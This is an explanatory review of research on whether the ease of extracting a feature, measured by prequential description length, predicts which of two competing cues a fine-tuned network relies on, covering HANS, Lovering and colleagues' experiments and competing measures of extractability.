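# Feature extractability as a predictor of which cue a neural network adopts

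## Two rules that fit the same training data

A neural network that classifies inputs relies on features, which are properties of the input that help predict the label. Training data often contain more than one feature that would be sufficient, so the labels don't determine which one the network will use. Extractability is how easily a classifier can decode a feature from the input, or from a network's internal representation of the input. Since about 2020, several research groups have tested whether extractability predicts which feature a network will use. They train networks on data in which two features predict the label equally well, or nearly so, and check which one the trained network relies on.

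*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) introduces its experiments on language models with an example of sixteen short reviews. Eight praise a film and are labeled 1, while the other eight complain about a restaurant and are labeled 0.

A classifier that detects praise and one that detects films both label all sixteen training reviews correctly, even though the second cannot tell praise from complaint. More data of the same kind would not separate them, and neither would the usual test on held-back reviews, since those reviews would also come from happy filmgoers and unhappy diners. Separating them requires a review such as "the best noodles I have had in years", which the praise detector labels 1 and the film detector labels 0.

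### Four groups of examples

Suppose the experimenter wants a sentiment classifier. Positive sentiment is the target feature, which determines the label by the experimenter's definition. Being about a film is the competing feature, which fits the training labels but will not fit the test labels. Both features are binary, so a review either has or lacks each one. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) sort examples into four groups by which of two such features they contain.

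| Group | Review | Sentiment rule answers | Topic rule answers | Number among the sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Praises a film | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Neither | Complains about a restaurant | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Target only | Praises a restaurant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Competing only | Complains about a film | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sixteen reviews form an ambiguous training set because both features predict every label in it. A disambiguating test set draws on the last two rows, where the features predict different labels. It needs both rows because two more rules also fit the sixteen reviews, "positive and about a film" and "positive or about a film". A network that follows the second of these would label the noodle review 1, as a sentiment classifier would, and the two would differ only on a complaint about a film.

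Si and colleagues score a model on 1,200 such test items, half from each of the two rows, and count how often its answers match each feature. Since the features always disagree on these items, the two accuracies add up to 1. A sentiment accuracy of 0.95 means the model follows sentiment on 95% of the items. Scores near 0.5 are harder to interpret, because a model can get them either by mixing the two features or by answering 1 to every item.

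Real training data are seldom perfectly ambiguous. If two of the eight restaurant complaints are replaced with complaints about films, still labelled 0, the topic rule gets only fourteen of the sixteen reviews right. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call how reliably a feature predicts the label its predictivity. Topic now has a predictivity of 87.5%, and sentiment still has 100%. The two new reviews are counter-evidence against the topic rule, and their share of the training set, the counter-evidence rate, is 12.5%. The labels now favour the sentiment rule, but a network can still fit them all by keeping the topic rule and memorising the two exceptions.

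A conflict test can show that a network prefers topic to sentiment only if the network can learn to recognise both. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore first train each model on each feature separately, with unambiguous labels, and compare two features only in models that learn both.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and probing

Most of the networks in these experiments had already learned a lot from pretraining, a long first stage of training on text without human labels, before they were trained on examples containing the two features. BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, was pretrained on 3.3 billion words of English to predict masked words and whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter stage that adjusts the network's weights using labelled examples of one task. The sixteen reviews could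 serve as a very small fine-tuning set.

The sixteen reviews could also serve as a prompt for in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user writes out the reviews, each followed by its label, adds a new review without a label, and takes the model's most probable continuation as its answer. When Si and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 this way, it mostly relied on sentiment.

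Both procedures end in an answer, which reveals little about the other information inside the network. To detect that information, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one feature from the vectors of numbers the network computes for each input. They usually freeze the network first. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) explains that an unfrozen network could rearrange its representations to suit the probe's task, and the probe would then measure something the network did not contain before. A successful probe for sentiment shows that the vectors encode sentiment, but the same network might still sort by topic after fine-tuning on the sixteen reviews.

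### The word-overlap puzzle

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) drew attention to that gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses. The paper studied textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that networks trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, would adopt the crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The doctor was advised by the lawyer" and "The lawyer advised the doctor", but the wrong one for "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

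In MNLI's training data, the rule holds for about 90% of pairs with full overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 such pairs where the label agreed with the rule and 261 where it did not. They then built a test set, HANS, to tell the two rules apart. It contains a thousand examples from each of thirty sentence templates, and overlap gives the wrong answer for half of the examples.

BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS it was nearly always right when the answer was "entailment" and mostly wrong when it was not. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, such as the judge and the lawyer, BERT scored 0%, where guessing would have given 50%. Three other networks, which had no comparable pretraining, did about as badly or worse. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers were right about equally often when the answer was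 "entailment" (75%) and when it was not (77%), so word overlap probably didn't mislead them.

The 0% result comes from one fine-tuned BERT network, and accuracy varied greatly with the model and the sentence construction. A retest from the same year, *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019), found that the smaller version of BERT reached 73% on subject and object swaps and the larger version 99%. But both scored below 2% on sentences like "The judges heard the actors resigned", which does not imply that the judges heard the actors.

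The result was puzzling because probes can recover semantic roles from BERT. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, froze BERT and trained probes to identify these roles. Given "Mary pushed John", the probe must identify Mary as the one who pushes and John as the one who gets pushed. A network that used this information could not confuse the judge who calls with the judge who receives the call. Lovering and colleagues cite the result as accuracy above 90%, but it is an F1 score, which combines the share of correct detections with the share of cases found. The smaller BERT scored 91.3, and a probe that saw only the words without their context scored 75.4. The swapped sentences contain exactly the same words, so only the information behind the additional 16 or so points can help tell them apart. That is still a substantial amount of information for a network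 that scores 0%.

The probes tested BERT before it was fine-tuned on MNLI, so fine-tuning may have erased the information about roles. McCoy and colleagues think this is unlikely because MNLI is tiny compared with BERT's pretraining text. They mostly blame the training set. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule are 10% of the overlapping pairs but less than 0.07% of MNLI, and even these are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a network can keep the overlap rule and add a separate one for negation.

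They also tried to correct the problem by adding 30,000 new sentence pairs to MNLI and retraining all four networks. The new pairs used the same templates as HANS but none of its sentences. Assuming half of them contradicted the overlap rule, as half of HANS does, the share of training examples that contradicted it rose to about 3.6%, roughly fifty times the original share. Three of the networks then did very well on HANS. The fourth, which ignores word order, failed where order mattered. BERT's score on MNLI hardly changed. BERT had been able to learn the better rule before, but the original data had not been enough to make it do so.

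### Ease of extraction and counter-evidence

Lovering and colleagues propose that the amount of counter-evidence needed depends on the two features. A classifier can read from a sentence's representation both whether the word "dog" occurs and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", but the second is harder to extract. Reporting only whether a probe succeeds hides this difference. A classifier may be able to decode both word overlap and semantic roles from BERT, yet find one much more easily than the other.

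They hypothesize that whether a fine-tuned network uses the target feature depends on both the counter-evidence rate and the target's extractability relative to the competing feature. They measure extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels. If the target is as easy to extract as its competitor, a few counter-examples, or none, should be enough for the network to adopt it. If the target is much harder to extract, the network should keep using the competing feature until counter-examples are common. On this account, BERT relied on word overlap because roles were harder to extract and MNLI contained almost no counter-examples.

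The hypothesis concerns prediction. Lovering and colleagues say plainly that they have not established that extractability causes the choice.

The two-feature model simplifies MNLI, the case that prompted it. Lovering and colleagues assume one target feature and one competing feature, and that the target never occurs alone in training. But only 2,158 of MNLI's 392,702 pairs combine full overlap with entailment. Since entailment is one of three labels, most entailed pairs must belong to the target-only group, which lacks full overlap. A network that learned only strict overlap would get those pairs wrong, so whatever BERT learned from MNLI was looser than the rule in the two-feature model. The cleanest tests of the hypothesis use data that experimenters built for the purpose.

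### Rival vocabularies

Papers on this subject rarely use the same terms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, follows one problem under the three names in its title and a fourth, "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (May 2026) still lists the lack of a unified formal definition as an open problem.

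Whether a feature is "spurious" depends on the task, though the name suggests a fault in the feature itself. In the survey's example of landbird and waterbird photographs, the background is spurious for classifying the bird but relevant for classifying the habitat. Statistics alone do not determine which features are spurious. *UNMASK* (2026) counts a correlation as spurious when an attribute changes the probability of a label, but in the sixteen reviews both sentiment and topic do that. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls an attribute of an image "core" if it is always part of the object's definition, which someone has to supply.

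The term "shortcut" has a different drawback. Hermann and colleagues use it only for a feature that is less predictive and easier to use, so the term already implies ease of use, whose effect is in question. "Competing feature" does not imply that the feature is easier to use.

Papers use different terms for how easy a feature is to extract. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, call a feature easy or difficult according to how complex a network must be to extract it, while Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write of simple and complex features. The meaning of "disambiguating" also varies. It usually describes test items, but in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) it describes a training corpus that contains evidence for one of the two rules.

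| Term | Meaning | Nearest terms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Target feature | Fixes the label by the experimenter's definition | "Core" in Hermann and colleagues and *Salient ImageNet*; "linguistic" in Warstadt and colleagues; "default" in Si and colleagues |
| Competing feature | Fits most or all training labels but not the test labels | "Spurious" in Lovering and colleagues; "shortcut" in Hermann and colleagues; "surface" in Warstadt and colleagues; "distractor" in Si and colleagues |
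| Extractability | How easily a classifier can decode a feature | "Easy" and "difficult" in Hermann and Lampinen; "simple" and "complex" in Kasetty and colleagues; "availability" in Hermann and colleagues, which covers anything that makes a model use a feature more than its reliability warrants |
| Predictivity | Share of training examples on which a feature agrees with the label | Same word in Hermann and colleagues |
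| Counter-evidence rate | Share of training examples with the competing feature and without the target | "S-only rate" in Lovering and colleagues; share of "inoculating data" in Warstadt and colleagues, which also include target-only examples |
| Ambiguous training set | Both features predict every label | "Underspecified demonstrations" in Si and colleagues |
| Disambiguating test set | The two features call for different labels on every item | "Challenge set" in Lovering and colleagues, a somewhat wider term |

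## Measuring how easily a feature is extracted

A probe's accuracy does not show how much training data it needed. Two probes may reach 99% accuracy on different features of the same network, one after fifty labelled sentences and the other after fifty thousand.

Accuracy can even rank two tasks in the wrong order. Voita and Titov (2020) found this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They compared the real tags (noun, verb and so on) with a control task in which each word has one randomly chosen tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising them word by word. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. The random tags had an advantage on this layer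 because they depend only on the word, while real tags can also depend on context, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. But the random tags were much harder by description length, which also counts the effort of learning. They took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real tags. On this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but their description length was not shorter in any of the ten.

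### Sending labels with a classifier that learns

To see how description length works, suppose Alice has a set of sentences labelled for one feature, Bob has only the sentences, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a pattern that Bob can learn from the sentences, she needs fewer bits.

The better a classifier predicts a label, the fewer bits it takes to send the label. If Alice and Bob share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability *p*, an ideal code sends that label in −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.014 bits for 0.99, and 6.6 bits for 0.01. The total over all the labels is the log-loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimise. Without a classifier, each label takes log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. This is the uniform code, which uses 1 bit per label for a feature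 that is either present or absent.

Bob doesn't have a trained classifier, though, and sending him all its weights could cost more than the labels. The prequential code, which goes back to work by Dawid and by Rissanen in 1984, avoids this by having Bob train his own copy. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and the random seeds. Then they go through the labels in blocks:

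1. Alice sends the first block at the uniform cost.
2. Both train the agreed classifier on that block. Since everything else is the same, they end up with identical classifiers.
3. Alice sends the second block with the help of this classifier and pays its log-loss on the new labels.
4. Both train a classifier on the first two blocks, Alice uses it to send the third, and they continue until Bob has every label.
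5. The description length is the sum of what the blocks cost.

In Voita and Titov's notation, with inputs *x* and labels *y*, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

There are *S* blocks, *t*ᵢ is the number of labels Bob has after block *i*, and θᵢ denotes the weights of the classifier that both have trained on those labels. The first term is the code length of the first block's labels under a uniform code, and the sum adds the log-loss on each later block. Voita and Titov end their blocks after 0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling each time, so the last block is the second half of the dataset. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that the classical version of the code retrains after every label, and that larger blocks only save computation.

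Each classifier has to predict labels it has not yet trained on, so memorising earlier labels helps only as far as it carries over to new inputs. A feature that is hard to extract has a high total because predictions stay poor through the early and middle blocks, even if they are nearly perfect by the last. The total resembles the area under a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of training examples.

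The total depends on the code used to compute it, so it is not a measure of a feature's true complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares prequential estimates of the information in a model with estimates from another code, in which a student model learns from a series of teacher models. The prequential estimates are typically several times larger. Comparing two features under the same code is safer than interpreting either feature's total alone.

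### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 1,600 sentences and two features, whether the word "dog" occurs and whether "dog" is the subject of "run". A classifier trained on all 1,600 sentences detects either feature almost perfectly. The table gives the code length for each feature's labels when they are sent in five blocks.

| Labels in the block | Labels already sent | "Dog" occurs: bits per label | Block cost | "Dog" is the subject of "run": bits per label | Block cost |
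|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.20 | 120 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.90 | 180 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.40 | 160 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.05 | 40 |
| **1,600** | | | **136** | | **600** |

Lovering and colleagues base their prediction on relative extractability, which is the description length of the competing feature divided by that of the target feature, the one the experimenter wants the network to learn. A ratio below 1 means that the competing feature is easier to extract. If the target is the rule about subjects, the ratio is 136/600, or about 0.23. If the target is instead the rule about the word's occurrence, the ratio is about 4.4.

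This ratio partly reflects the procedure. The first block adds 100 bits to both features' totals because it is encoded before any learning has taken place, and without those bits the ratio would be 0.07. The ratio also depends on the size of the dataset. After 400 labels the totals are 120 and 400 bits, a ratio of 0.30. Ratios can therefore be compared only between pairs of features measured on datasets of the same size, divided into the same blocks.

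*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) divides the length of the uniform code by the description length to remove the effect of the number of labels. This ratio, called compression, is 1 when the classifier saves nothing over the uniform code. In the example, the harder feature has a compression of 2.7 over all 1,600 labels but exactly 1 over the first 400. Compression puts datasets of different sizes on one scale, but a feature that takes 500 examples to learn will still look unlearnable in a set of 400.

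### Which examples go into each length

Lovering and colleagues measure one feature while keeping the other constant. In the example of film and restaurant reviews, where topic competes with sentiment, the description length of topic comes from a classifier that separates negative film reviews from negative restaurant reviews. Sentiment can't help the classifier because it is the same in every review. In their terms, the classifier separates competing-only examples from examples with neither feature.

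There are two ways to do the same for the target. One compares examples that have only the target feature with examples that have neither feature (praise for restaurants against complaints about restaurants). The other compares examples that have both features with examples that have only the competing feature (praise for films against complaints about films). Lovering and colleagues use the second in their language experiments because sentences with only the target feature are often hard to generate.

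Their synthetic experiments use sequences of ten numbers. The main text describes the first method for these experiments, but it reports the lengths that the appendix lists under the second. This makes little difference to the conclusions, because both methods rank the four target features in the same order of difficulty. The lengths do differ for the hardest feature, which is whether the first and last numbers are equal. The first method gives 607,000 bits and the second gives 398,000.

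They trained these classifiers without freezing any parameters, whereas Voita and Titov froze the language model and trained only a probe on top. With every weight free to change, the description length measures how quickly the whole network can learn the feature from its starting weights, rather than what a fixed set of vectors contains. A feature that is barely readable in the top layer may still have a short description length if a small change in a lower layer makes it easier to read. Training all the weights is arguably the better choice for predicting fine-tuning, which also changes all of them. In the synthetic experiments the network had no pretraining, so the description lengths there reflect only the architecture and the training procedure.

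The figure of 398,000 bits is surprisingly high, because Alice could have sent the labels for all 200,000 sequences in 200,000 bits without a classifier. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting on the small early blocks. The first block has only 200 sequences, and the numbers in them cover at most 4% of a vocabulary of 50,000. A classifier can memorise these sequences and then make confident guesses about the next block. If it gives its answers a probability of 99% and half of them are wrong, each label takes about 3.3 bits on average, compared with one bit without a classifier.

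The overconfidence almost certainly lasted beyond the first few blocks, since the average over the entire dataset was still about 2 bits per label. A code length above that of the uniform code shows that the feature is hard for this network, but the size of the excess depends partly on how confident the network is when it guesses. Two hard features could therefore differ in code length only because the network guesses more confidently on one of them.

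### What other measures take as given

A feature's description length depends on the learner and the dataset. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, writes it explicitly as a function of the probe, the network and the datasets used to train each. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) similarly warns that the information a learner absorbs, as the paper defines it, depends on the learning algorithm and is not a property of the representation. Other measures of how easily a feature is extracted hold different factors fixed.

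| Measure | What it takes as given | What makes a feature easy |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential description length | Starting weights, training procedure, dataset of a certain size | The network predicts it well after few labels |
| Linear decodability before training | Architecture and random starting weights | A linear classifier can read it from the untrained network |
| Area under the loss curve | Starting weights, training procedure, dataset | The loss on held-back data falls quickly during training |
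| Alignment with the tangent kernel | Architecture and starting weights | It lies in a direction that gradient training learns fast |
| V-information | A family of permitted classifiers | The best classifier in the family predicts it well |
| Bayesian model evidence | A fixed representation, a family of probes, a dataset | A simple probe explains its labels |
| Difficulty by construction | A mathematical definition of the feature | The definition makes it simple |

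Linear decodability before training takes the least computation to measure, and Hermann and Lampinen use it for artificial features and images. It cannot distinguish between the difficulty of features that a linear classifier cannot decode. For example, whether two switches are in different positions and whether an odd number of ten switches are on would both score near chance in many untrained networks, yet the first is far easier to learn. The measure also does not account for pretraining, which may be the main reason a grammatical feature is easy for BERT.

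V-information measures how much the best classifier in a chosen family reduces uncertainty about the label. Its ideal form assumes unlimited training data, so it would be almost the same for the two probes with 99% accuracy at the start of this section, although their description lengths would differ greatly.

The area under the loss curve is closer to description length, and Lovering and colleagues report similar overall trends with it. But the area sums the loss over training time, while the prequential code sums it over increasing amounts of data, and the two measures sometimes disagreed. The weakest of their five language models combined older, context-free word vectors with a recurrent network. In that model, relative extractability no longer correlated with the switching point (the counter-evidence rate at which the model adopts the target feature) when they used the area instead of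 the prequential code.

Description length can also rank features differently as the dataset grows, because it is measured for a dataset of one particular size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Suppose a classifier quickly learns to predict one feature with 90% accuracy and improves no further, but needs a thousand labels to make any progress on another, which it then predicts perfectly. The first feature has the shorter description length in a small dataset, and the second in a large one. Whitney and colleagues prefer to fix the loss that a predictor should reach and measure how hard it is to reach it. This removes the dependence on dataset size but requires choosing a target loss.

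Bayesian model evidence is closely related to description length. It is the probability a model gives to the observed labels, averaged over its prior on the weights. This equals the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The negative logarithms of these factors are the code lengths of the individual labels in a prequential code that updates by Bayes' rule after each label. The evidence tends to be higher for simple models because a very flexible model spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels and leaves little for the set that occurred.

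*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) uses the model evidence to choose the best probe for each representation from a family of linear and small nonlinear probes. In tests on words and grammatical relations, the best probe was usually nonlinear. This is a reason not to equate "easy to extract" with "a linear probe can read it", since a small nonlinear probe may easily extract a feature that a linear one cannot. Ease also varied with the representation. Tense was easier to extract from fastText, which represents a word by its letter sequences and ignores context, while grammatical case was easier to extract from BERT in every language tested except Turkish.

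Researchers who design their own features can set the difficulty without measuring it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) gives networks a string of bits whose label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A ten-bit string has 252 possible halves and a twenty-bit string has 184,756, so longer strings are harder by design. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, coped better with noisy labels, but simpler feed-forward networks did better on complex features when they had plenty of data. Paren did not match the two in size or training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. It still shows that the same two lengths can differ much more in difficulty for one network than for another.

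Paren also found that transformers sometimes ended up less accurate when they trained on more distinct examples for the same number of steps. In that situation, a later classifier in prequential coding could predict worse than an earlier one only because it made fewer passes over each example, and the description length would then partly reflect the training schedule.

These disagreements may be rare in practice. Paren surveys several more definitions of a simple feature, such as the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary or the number of parameters a model needs, and expects them to be highly correlated because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. But Paren makes an exception for carefully constructed functions, which many experiments on competing features use.

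### Description length as a measure of inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Lovering and colleagues argue that probes can measure the inductive bias of a pretrained network. They therefore consider a linguistic feature sufficiently encoded when it is as available to the network as the surface features of the text. Judging a probe's F1 score of 91 for semantic roles in BERT by this standard requires measuring the competing feature too.

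Immer and colleagues treat measuring inductive bias as the sole purpose of probing. They define a representation's bias for a task as the evidence under the best available probe, and they point out that their method doesn't require assuming which features are spurious, as that of Lovering and colleagues does. This generality is a drawback when comparing two features. If sixteen reviews fit both sentiment and topic, the two rules give them the same labels and therefore the same evidence, which can't show which rule the representation favours. Comparing the features requires labelling data by each of them separately, as Lovering and colleagues do.

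*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes a different criticism of measures like that of Immer and colleagues. These measures reduce inductive bias to one number, which cannot help decide between explanations of where the bias comes from. A short description length has the same limitation, because the number of bits would be the same whether pretraining, the architecture or the optimiser made the feature easy to extract.

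### Is the prediction circular?

One could object that the hypothesis is true by definition. Lovering and colleagues call a feature extractable if a network learns it quickly in isolation, and then predict that the same kind of network will tend to use it when a second feature is present. If the feature learned faster in isolation must also be the one the network uses when both are present, the experiments only confirm what the definition already implies.

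The design of the experiments gives this objection some force. The networks used to measure extractability have the same architecture and starting weights as the networks whose choice of feature it is meant to predict, and all their weights are free to change. In the language experiments, even the data overlap. The target feature's description length is measured by separating examples with both features from examples with only the competing feature. When the counter-evidence rate is 50%, half of the fine-tuning set has only the competing feature, and much of the rest has both. Fine-tuning on such a set largely repeats the measurement, so a target that is easy to learn in one will probably be easy to learn in the other.

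The overlap disappears as the counter-evidence rate approaches zero. In an ambiguous training set both features predict every label, while in each measuring run only one of them varies. The description lengths therefore don't show what a network does when it could use either feature. It might learn the faster feature and stop because that feature already predicts every label, or it might learn both and combine them. Two networks could have identical description lengths for both features and still differ in this respect, which a conflict test would reveal.

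A network can also rely on the faster-learned feature at first and then rely on it less. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on an easy feature that agreed with the label 65% of the time and a difficult one that agreed 90% of the time. Before training, a decoder could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but could not read the difficult one above chance. The networks learned the easy feature first, and their use of it peaked early. They relied on it less as they learned the difficult feature, though their use of it stayed above chance. This result refutes the claim that a network always ends up favouring the feature it learns faster, but it doesn't show what happens when both features are equally predictive.

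The definition also does not specify how much evidence it takes to overcome a given difference in extractability. A target with four times the description length of its competitor might need counter-examples in 1% of the training data or in 20%. Whether the comparison between the features matters is another empirical question. A hard target might need many counter-examples regardless of its competitor, in which case its own description length would predict the switching point best. Lovering and colleagues found that the ratio of the two description lengths predicted the switching point better than the target's length did in all five of their language models, though in two of them the competitor's length alone did almost as well.

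Some measures of extractability do not require training the network on the feature, such as how well the feature can be decoded from an untrained network, or a difficulty level set by the experimenter. These measures are less open to the charge of circularity. If they also predict which feature a network adopts, the prediction cannot be explained simply by earlier training of the same network on the same feature.

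## Ease of extraction against counter-evidence in fine-tuned language models

Lovering and colleagues tested their hypothesis first on number sequences, where they could control every example, and then on English sentences. In both experiments, they started with an ambiguous training set, replaced a growing share of it with counter-examples, which contain only the competing feature, and recorded how many the network needed before it stopped relying on that feature.

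### Number sequences

The first experiment used a small LSTM with no pretraining. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads its input one symbol at a time. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The competing feature was always whether the number 2 occurs in the sequence, and its labels took about 400 bits to send. The target was one of four features that differ greatly in difficulty.

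| Target feature | Description length in bits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 290 | about 1.3 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175,740 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242,200 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397,640 | 0.001 |

The training set initially had 200,000 sequences, half with both a 2 and the target feature, labeled 1, and half with neither, labeled 0. Lovering and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the set with sequences that contained a 2 without the target and were labeled 0. Predicting the label from the 2 alone gets 90% of the training labels right at a counter-evidence rate of 10%, but only half of them at 50%. The test set had 1,000 sequences for each of the four combinations of the two features, including the target without a 2, which never occurred in training.

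When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors on any group once the counter-evidence rate reached 0.1% (200 sequences). When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network still failed even when counter-examples made up a large part of the training set. With the harder targets, it eventually gave the right answer when the target occurred with a 2, but not when the target occurred alone.

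The contrast is large, but it comes from three targets with ratios of 0.001 or 0.002 and one with a ratio near 1, with none in between. Finding a 1 is the same problem as finding a 2, so the true ratio for the easy target should be almost exactly 1. The measured 1.3 suggests how noisy such short description lengths are, with the first block contributing a fixed 200 bits to both sides of the ratio.

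The experiment also cannot show that it matters how the two features compare, because the competing feature was the same throughout. The results would have been the same if the network needed many counter-examples for any hard-to-extract target, whatever feature it competed with.

### Grammar against surface features

In the second experiment, both features varied. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to fill in masked words, GPT-2 to predict the next word, and T5 to turn one text into another. The fifth was an LSTM that reads GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context.

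The target feature was whether a sentence obeys one of three rules. A verb must agree in number with its subject, even if another noun comes between them. Negative polarity items, such as "ever" and "any", need a negation or something similar to govern them. In a filler-gap dependency, a verb such as "recognize" can lack an object only if a word like "what" fills that role. The examples below show one competing feature for each rule.

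| Rule (target) | Competing feature | Both features, label 1 | Competing feature only, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The noun before the verb is singular | "The teachers of the lawyer sing" | "The teachers of the lawyer sings" |
| Negative polarity | The sentence contains a negation | "No student who was wrong ever resigned" | "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" |
| Filler-gap | The main verb is in the past tense | "I knew what he recognized" | "I knew what he recognized someone" |

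Other competing features were sentence length, certain words at the beginning of the sentence, and whether its nouns were singular or plural. Combining these with simpler and more complex sentence patterns gave twenty pairs of features. Each training set had 2,000 sentences, so a counter-evidence rate of 0.1% meant two counter-examples and 50% meant 1,000. With seven rates and three random seeds for each pair, the five models required 2,100 fine-tuning runs.

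Two of the filler-gap pairs differ mainly in their competing feature. In one, the grammatical sentences are longer than the ungrammatical ones, and in the other, their nouns are singular instead of plural. In every model, the description length of the grammatical rule differed by less than a factor of two between these pairs. But the description length of noun number was roughly fifteen times that of sentence length in some models, and more than a hundred times in others. The grammatical rule was therefore harder to extract than sentence length but easier to extract than noun number.

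Lovering and colleagues' learning curves show how a difference in extractability between the target and competing features affects a fine-tuned model. When the target was easier to extract, the models solved the task properly even at a counter-evidence rate of zero. At that rate the competing feature also predicted every label, so the preference for grammaticality had to come from the pretrained weights, the architecture or the way the models were trained. When the target was much harder to extract, the models kept accepting ungrammatical sentences that had the competing feature until the counter-evidence rate was much higher. T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 all followed this pattern.

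### The switching point

To compare all twenty pairs, Lovering and colleagues reduce each curve to its switching point, the lowest counter-evidence rate they tested at which the model's F-score on the test set exceeds 0.99. The measure is coarse because they tested only seven rates. If a model falls short with 20 counter-examples and succeeds with 100, its switching point is 5%, although 30 counter-examples might have been enough.

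They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the switching point and several measures of extractability. This correlation depends only on how the pairs rank on each measure. It would be −1 if every increase in the relative extractability of the target came with a lower switching point.

| Model | Ratio of the two lengths | Difference between the two lengths | Competing feature's length alone | Target feature's length alone |
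|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The ratio has the expected sign in all five models, and the difference between the two lengths works about as well. The target's own length is a poor predictor. It has almost no relation to the switching point for GPT-2, and even for T5, where it does best, it predicts less well than the ratio. The competing feature's length is a better predictor than the target's in every model except T5, and for RoBERTa it alone predicts the switching point practically as well as the ratio.

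The twenty targets were all variants of three grammatical rules and varied little in difficulty, so this experiment is a weak test of how much the target's difficulty matters. Within any one model, the longest target description was at most about nine times the shortest. For the competing features, the longest was between 15 and almost 300 times the shortest, depending on the model. Most of the variation in the ratio therefore came from the competitor. In the number-sequence experiment, the competitor was fixed and the target varied more than a thousandfold, and the target's difficulty made a great difference. Neither experiment varied both features widely, which would be the best way to test whether the ratio matters.

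Twenty pairs are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.8 for GPT-2's correlation of −0.50, and from about −0.6 to −0.9 for BERT's −0.82. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because many pairs share a grammatical rule or a type of competitor and so are not independent. The order of the models in the table therefore means little, but five correlations of this size and the same sign are unlikely to all be due to chance.

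T5 needed more counter-examples than the other pretrained models, but this may be due to how Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned it. T5 was pretrained to answer in text, but they had trouble fine-tuning it to do so and put a linear classifier on top instead, which also made it more comparable with the other models. They warn against concluding that BERT needs less data than T5.

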